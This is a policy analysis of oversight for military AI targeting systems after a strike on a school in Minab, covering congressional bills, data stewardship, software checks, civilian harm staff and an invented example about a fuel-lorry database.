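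Both chambers are working on AI provisions for the fiscal 2027 bill. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee voted 18 to 9 for a version that would write much of the directive into law. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) credits this to an amendment by Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat from Arizona. If enacted, the amendment would limit how far the Pentagon could loosen its rules under Trump's order. But Kelly voted against the full bill, citing its $1.15 trillion cost and the administration's lack of transparency.

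*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) attributes most of the text to Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and substantial parts to a bill by Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. The text would require the Pentagon to let people supervise and stop the systems it covers, keep records of the data and logic used to select targets, and collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

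After Minab, those records could have shown investigators which entry led to the strike. The near-miss reports might help before a strike happens, if officers who caught a school on a target list had to report it. But it isn't clear that a wrong database entry would count as a failure of an AI system. The Pentagon's testing office would check whether the systems work as expected, and its proposed budget for the year is down by two-thirds.

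The U.S. Senate bill S.4682 also seems to focus on weapons. It defines "ultimate human responsibility" as a commander's or operator's ability to understand, supervise and stop a weapon system. If the final defence bill uses a similar definition, an officer could have full control of a missile without knowing how old the target data is.

The House version is less detailed but covers more. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, it would extend Pentagon policy to AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force, specifically including systems for target development. Bryan Clark, a defence analyst at the Hudson Institute, called this a "big change" and linked it to the use of decision-support systems in the Iran war.

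This text would clearly cover Maven. The subcommittee's draft, published by the House Armed Services Committee, also includes a programme for reporting AI incidents. But Basumallik and colleagues note that the Pentagon would have a year to update its policy, and Liang finds that the House leaves more of the details to the Pentagon. The updated policy could require screens to show officers the age of each record, or it could merely repeat that humans are responsible.

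The House text has another gap, because it covers only systems that use AI. MIDB doesn't seem to use AI, even though its wrong entry was the original fault in Minab. MARS, which will replace MIDB, has automated features that might bring it within the rule, so the same wrong record could come under the policy once someone copied it into MARS. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's separate bill in the U.S. Senate (2026) goes further in one respect by including essential logistics in its list of AI uses.

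Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor at Caucasus International University in Georgia, told Small Wars Journal (2026) that making the directive law is necessary but not enough, because human oversight could become ceremonial. *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Wilbanks and Chappell, 2026) also identifies important gaps in the Senate's plans for protecting civilians.

Both versions were committee drafts, and Congress can still change or drop any of these provisions. In late October, the Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress to put strong safeguards in the bill. Together, the Senate's record-keeping rules and the House's wider scope would let investigators trace a recommendation from Maven back to its source, but neither would require the DIA to correct that source.

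## Where oversight could sit

People who want to prevent another Minab have suggested changes at nearly every stage from analysis to the launch order. No single change would have stopped all the strikes described so far, because some resulted from incorrect records and others from a failure to pass on correct information.

### The owner of the data

The DIA could put an expiry date on each facility record, which would also show when somebody last confirmed what the building was for. After two years, for example, nobody could add the building to a target list until an analyst had checked its use again. US commands already set a maximum age for the intelligence behind approved targets, so this would extend an existing rule to the database.

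Reviewers approved the Minab site several times, so an expiry date that any review could extend would have achieved nothing. Only an examination of the building's current use should extend the date. The area that each record covers also matters. dolos, the former intelligence officer who compared Minab with Belgrade, assumes that one entry covered the whole compound. If so, an analyst could correctly confirm that the compound was still a naval base and, by doing so, renew the school's military status.

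Rechecking the records might be manageable. Suppose a database has 100,000 records (an invented figure) that expire every two years, so analysts must check 50,000 a year. At half an hour each, the checks would take 25,000 hours, or the working time of about 15 analysts. At a full day each, the agency would need about 235 analysts and would probably have to limit the rule to buildings in a war plan.

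Someone also has to handle doubts about a record. The "responsible producer" is currently an organisation, but a named steward would be one person answerable for the record. In July Senator Kaine's office asked Hegseth what formal procedures analysts have for reporting concerns about a target, and how the target is reviewed afterwards. The officer who doubted the target in Belgrade had only phone calls and a meeting that never took place. A workable procedure might give the steward a deadline to accept or reject each concern in writing, and mark the building as disputed on every screen until then.

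Some targeting experts also hope that linking databases will reduce errors, according to the *Los Angeles Times* report that The Decoder summarises. A link could have put the 2019 note about the school beside the official entry. But links can spread mistakes too, as the wrong match in Takhar did, so a steward would need to see where each item came from.

Together these measures could have saved the school, and probably the Chinese embassy, since its old address would have come up for renewal before 1999. They would not have helped in Kunduz or Gaza, where the information was correct.

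Minab is the best argument against relying on expiry dates. The Pentagon's target-development platform already had alerts about old intelligence, and commanders ignored them, according to CNN's sources, quoted by The New Arab. A stronger system would block an expired target until an officer outside the planning team signed an exception for that building. Commanders could still press for the strike, but they could no longer dismiss hundreds of warnings at once, and investigators would know who had signed each exception.

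### The software supplier

Software could look for contradictions that people miss. The *Los Angeles Times* report includes a proposal for a program that would automatically check public services such as Google Maps for every listing inside a target's outline, and alert a person if, for example, a "naval building" contained a primary school. This would probably have caught the error at Minab, because the school was in public business listings. A similar check of the Belgrade phone book would have revealed the embassy's new address.

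Palantir added related checks to Maven after the strike. According to Bloomberg, as quoted by Erfan, the checks "re-review underlying intelligence" for anything that would disqualify a target and flag errors "that human review missed". The description does not list the sources the software searches. If it searches only the official database, it could find two conflicting entries there, but not a note in an unconnected tool.

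Public maps have gaps, and an enemy could list a barracks as a school. An alert should therefore prompt someone to check the building, and should not be treated as proof of what it is.

A more serious problem is that useful software can make its users careless. In the earlier example of 1,000 targets with seven-year-old records, about 34 were wrong. One reviewer who catches 80% of them leaves about seven. If software first flags 70% of the wrong targets and staff remove them, about ten remain. A reviewer who then checks the unflagged targets as carefully as before leaves about two. But if the reviewer assumes that no alert means no problem, all ten remain, about three more than without the software.

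There is little public evidence that targeting software has protected civilians in practice. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an Airwars analysis of early military AI in Somalia, found no evidence that the AI reduced harm and found that civilian harm increased when the US introduced it. The increase may have other causes, such as a change in the number of strikes, and software from that period is a poor guide to a new program that checks records. Still, the finding is a good reason to ask for test results before relying on Maven's new checks.

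Palantir has a commercial reason to improve these systems. Time's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) describes the company's new focus on civilian protection as preparation for a divided Washington. But suppliers mostly build what their customers pay for, and an article in Just Security argues that tools to protect civilians or ensure legal compliance remain underfunded.

The Pentagon could change that through its contracts. In March it made Maven a "program of record", a status meant to secure long-term funding, as Brian Hudson explains in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026). The Pentagon could hide 100 records it knows to be wrong in a test copy of the system and base part of the payment on how many the software finds. It would also have to deduct money for false alarms, since a program could find every bad record by flagging every building.

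### The commander

Jack Shanahan holds that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, which would make verification the commander's duty. Wes Bryant, formerly of the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, took a similar view, telling The Intercept (2026) that although forces commonly rely on outdated imagery, the images and initial intelligence are "just the start" of a targeter's work.

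The most direct way to enforce this duty would be to make target vetting compulsory for planned attacks on fixed sites. The agencies would also have to change the question they answer, to what the building is used for now and which recent evidence shows it. Without that change, the agencies might have approved the school as a target again, even if vetting had been compulsory.

Other cases called for smaller rules. In Kunduz, the crew could have waited for headquarters to acknowledge the target's coordinates. In Takhar, a commander could have required evidence from a source other than the phone to show who was carrying it. But a rule works only if people follow it. The drone staff in Gaza were already supposed to identify each vehicle, and the fighter pilots over Iraq were supposed to report unidentified aircraft.

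People also need time to follow the rules. Wilbanks and Chappell ask whether operators can exercise independent judgment when they have to validate hundreds of recommendations under time pressure, and find that the Senate's AI bills leave this question unresolved. A command could set the pace of its attacks according to how many analysts it has to check targets. If checking a target properly takes two hours, 50 analysts working ten hours a day can check 250 targets a day. To attack 1,000 targets on the first day of a war, the command would need to start checking at least four days earlier or find more analysts.

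Commanders have good reasons to dislike such a limit. According to Klare, US officers value Maven's speed because it lets them disable Iranian forces quickly and keep them from recovering. Lieutenant Colonel Patricia Brennan, writing for The Washington Institute, cites Admiral Cooper's own assessment that the campaign he commanded achieved US military objectives in less than forty days. A shorter war can spare both soldiers and civilians. Some fixed targets are also urgent. If an air-defence radar keeps working for four extra days, several aircrews may die.

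This is a strong reason to check the most dangerous targets first, but a weak reason to attack the others without checking them. Analysts could check radars and missile sites before the war, then less urgent buildings as it continued. The public accounts of Minab don't explain why the building there had to be among the first 1,000 targets.

Making the commander responsible can also leave the data uncorrected, as the punishments after Belgrade did. If an investigation stops at the officer who approved a strike, the same wrong entry can remain in the data for the next strike. dolos thinks the Minab mistake most likely happened when the target was validated, long before the rush to attack.

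Shanahan is still right that the command must check. A commander who is held responsible for old data has a strong reason to demand better data from the DIA. But since commanders can't edit the DIA's records, an officer who removes a target should have to tell the steward why, and the steward should have to reply.

### Civilian harm staff

Civilian harm staff advise commanders but cannot stop an attack. A stronger role would let them put a target on hold, and only a higher headquarters could lift the hold. Most reformers ask for less. Wilbanks and Chappell, for example, want the Pentagon to rebuild its civilian harm procedures and judge targeting software partly by how well it identifies civilians and protected buildings.

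The power to hold a strike might have made the biggest difference in Gaza. The liaison office had the aid convoy's full plan but no authority over the drones. An officer in the brigade's control room with the plan and the power to stop a strike would have had a good chance of saving the aid workers. In Kunduz, an officer in the same position would first have needed to know where the gunship was aiming.

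Erfan reports that by the time of the Minab strike, the Pentagon had fewer than 20 civilian harm staff left, after cuts of about 90%. If a basic search for civilians takes half an hour per target, a team of ten could check 1,000 targets in 50 hours each. The one person left at Central Command would have needed 500 hours, or about three weeks of working around the clock. Independent oversight therefore needs a protected budget as well as the power to object. Congress could set a minimum number of staff by law.

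David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, doubts that such procedures would survive a major war. He argues in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* that targeting methods designed for fighting insurgents would probably be of little help against an opponent like China, because the speed and size of such a war would be so different. The Pentagon insists in its action plan that its approach works for both kinds of conflict.

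Deptula is probably right about moving targets in a war with China, but staff can look for schools and clinics near Chinese bases in peacetime, when there is no hurry. People with combat experience can do this work. ProPublica reports that Bryant's supervisor at the Civilian Protection Center was a veteran targeter who had also investigated war crimes for the United Nations.

A hold could also make it unclear who is responsible, because the law expects the commander to decide. An appeal to a higher commander would limit this problem, since the person who lifted the hold would be making the decision and would have the objection in writing.

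### Lawyers and testers

Lawyers could review decision-support systems before forces use them, as they do with weapons. Senator Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, introduced in June and not yet law, would require such a review for AI that combines intelligence or recommends targets for lethal operations. An official at least as senior as an under secretary of defence, or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, would have to confirm in writing that the system had passed realistic tests and the legal review. The Pentagon would also have to document the system's known limitations, monitor it in use and keep logs for investigators.

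A review like this would have been most valuable for Lavender. Before the program rated anybody, a lawyer who asked what "Hamas operative" meant in the training data could have objected to including civil defence workers. That objection could have changed thousands of ratings, while an officer with 20 seconds per name could correct only one at a time. For Maven, a reviewer might have discovered that staff were relying on warnings the software did not provide.

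According to Wilbanks and Chappell, Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill would require AI used for force to make no more errors than trained human operators. That standard could still allow mistakes like the one at Minab, where human reviewers passed the site for years, because software that repeated their mistake would have done no worse than they did. Senator Adam Schiff's bill would require testing with a realistic civilian presence. Those tests would help more if they included buildings that had recently changed use.

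Even a thorough review before deployment can't find a record that goes out of date the following year. Wilbanks and Chappell question whether people have meaningful control if they approve a system's final recommendation without examining the data and assumptions behind it. Lawyers can set conditions for the data, but someone else has to keep checking that the data meets them.

### Inspectors general, legislatures and courts

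Outside bodies are useful because the people who run a database may not want to publicize its faults. GAO reported MIDB's weaknesses almost six years before Minab, which shows auditors can find this sort of problem early. But GAO can only recommend changes, and it did not check whether particular buildings were still military.

An inspector general could do that with a random sample. Suppose 3.4% of a database's military sites have turned civilian, as in the earlier example. A sample of 400 would probably contain about 14 of them and give an estimate accurate to within about two percentage points. The sample would almost certainly miss any given building, including the school in Minab. But Congress would learn how inaccurate the database was, and the Pentagon could publish the percentage without naming any targets.

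Legislators can also demand answers in public. Human Rights Watch called for a congressional hearing on how the military distinguishes civilians from fighters and what part AI plays. *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) lists questions for defence officials on the same subjects.

Hudson goes further, proposing a rule that would require a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave harm to civilians. These steps would have come too late for the children in Minab, but they could have protected people near the thousands of targets that followed. DeCamp (2026), in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*, cites Bloomberg's finding that Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible.

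A complete pause would give the enemy time to recover, and perhaps a reason to fake civilian deaths. A narrower pause could cover only targets whose data has the same fault. After Minab, for instance, Central Command could have suspended attacks on buildings whose function nobody had confirmed for several years, while continuing to attack missile launchers that its drones could see.

Secrecy is the biggest obstacle for outsiders. Cohen's sources said the Pentagon and Central Command were restricting access to even basic planning details that the military services had usually shared with one another. Congress can ask for an unclassified summary by a fixed date, but it can't easily make the Pentagon comply. Common Dreams reports that Representative Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, complained at a hearing in May that the military used to acknowledge such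 mistakes quickly.

Exceptions can weaken a law too. The guidance under President Biden's 2024 memorandum, which Trump has since cancelled, provided for an "independent reviewing authority" and for protected routes for whistleblowers. Tech Policy Press pointed out that it also gave agencies wide discretion to waive its safeguards. An analyst defended the strict exceptions in two more recent bills, but told Responsible Statecraft that a determined Pentagon "will always find a way to get around Congress". Congress could at least require a report on every waiver, so that the Pentagon couldn't avoid the rules unnoticed.

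Courts have provided the least oversight. The British claim over the Takhar strike failed for lack of evidence. In 2010 a federal appeals court in Washington dismissed a lawsuit by the owners of a Sudanese medicine factory that American missiles had destroyed in 1998. The owners denied any link to terrorism, but the court held that judges could not decide whether the attack was justified. Courts are better placed to enforce narrower duties, such as a legal requirement that the Pentagon publish an audit.

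### An illustration: lorries on the targeting screen

The numbers in this example are invented, and no military is known to have adopted the rules it describes. An army's supply command keeps a database of 600 fuel lorries. The army owns 400, and clerks update those entries every day. The other 200 belong to local firms, which send a new list once a month. The firms replace about 5% of their lorries each month, so by the end of the month the database may be missing as many as ten, which hardly matters for paying invoices.

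The army now wants to connect the database to its targeting platform so that planners can see friendly lorries on the map. A planner also suggests a filter to highlight any lorry on the road that is not in the database, because it might belong to the enemy.

The connection itself triggers a review. Before anyone signs, staff write down the number plates of 100 hired lorries at a depot and find that four are missing from the database. The steward in the supply command therefore signs a statement that a listed lorry is probably friendly, but that an unlisted one may be too. The civilian harm officer adds that the hired drivers are civilians, and the lawyer advises that a missing entry is not evidence that a lorry is a military objective. A general outside the planning staff then approves the map but rejects the filter. The supplier must display the age of the hired firms' list beside the map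 and prevent users from creating the filter themselves.

| Event that triggers a review | Who signs | What the system logs |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting the database | The steward, for its accuracy; a general outside the planning staff, for its use | Test results, permitted uses and the date the approval expires |
| Using the data in a new way | The same two people | Who asked, why, and the decision |
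| Missing an update | The steward, before planners use the data again | The last good update and everyone who saw the old data |
| Overriding a warning | An officer outside the planning team | The target, the age of the data, what the screen showed and the reason |
| A strike that harms civilians or friendly troops | An investigator from outside the command | A saved copy of the data, the software version and what each user saw |

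Six months later, the inspector general repeats the number-plate test without warning. If many more than four lorries are missing, the approval lapses until the steward finds out why.

Gillibrand's bill is a useful model for the signatures and logs, but it probably wouldn't require this review. The bill applies to AI, and the lorry database is an ordinary list. The targeting platform would already have its approval, and the bill doesn't specifically require another when a new data source is added. It mentions "mission-critical logistics" in its definition of high-consequence AI, but not among the uses that the defence secretary must put in that category.

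The bill also requires a very senior official's signature. Brennan notes that the AI systems in the Iran war combined hundreds of intelligence sources, and an under secretary who had to approve every source would soon stop reading the forms. The illustration therefore has the under secretary approve the platform and a general approve each new source.

Urgent cases need a faster process. In extraordinary circumstances, the bill would let the Pentagon notify Congress up to 48 hours after a deployment instead of 15 days before. The army could similarly connect the lorry database for display only during an emergency, then complete the review within two days.

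Signing the paperwork could still become a routine that people complete without counting the lorries. The test at the depot is the best protection against that, because the steward has to report a number that somebody else can check.

Suppose that on the 27th of the month, a drone operator sees an unlisted lorry heading for the front. With the filter, the screen would have highlighted it as a possible enemy vehicle. Without the filter, the operator sees an unmarked lorry and a note that the hired firms' list is 26 days old. The operator calls the supply command, a clerk phones the firms, and one of them confirms that the lorry replaced another that broke down the week before. The clerk adds it to the database without waiting for the next monthly list.
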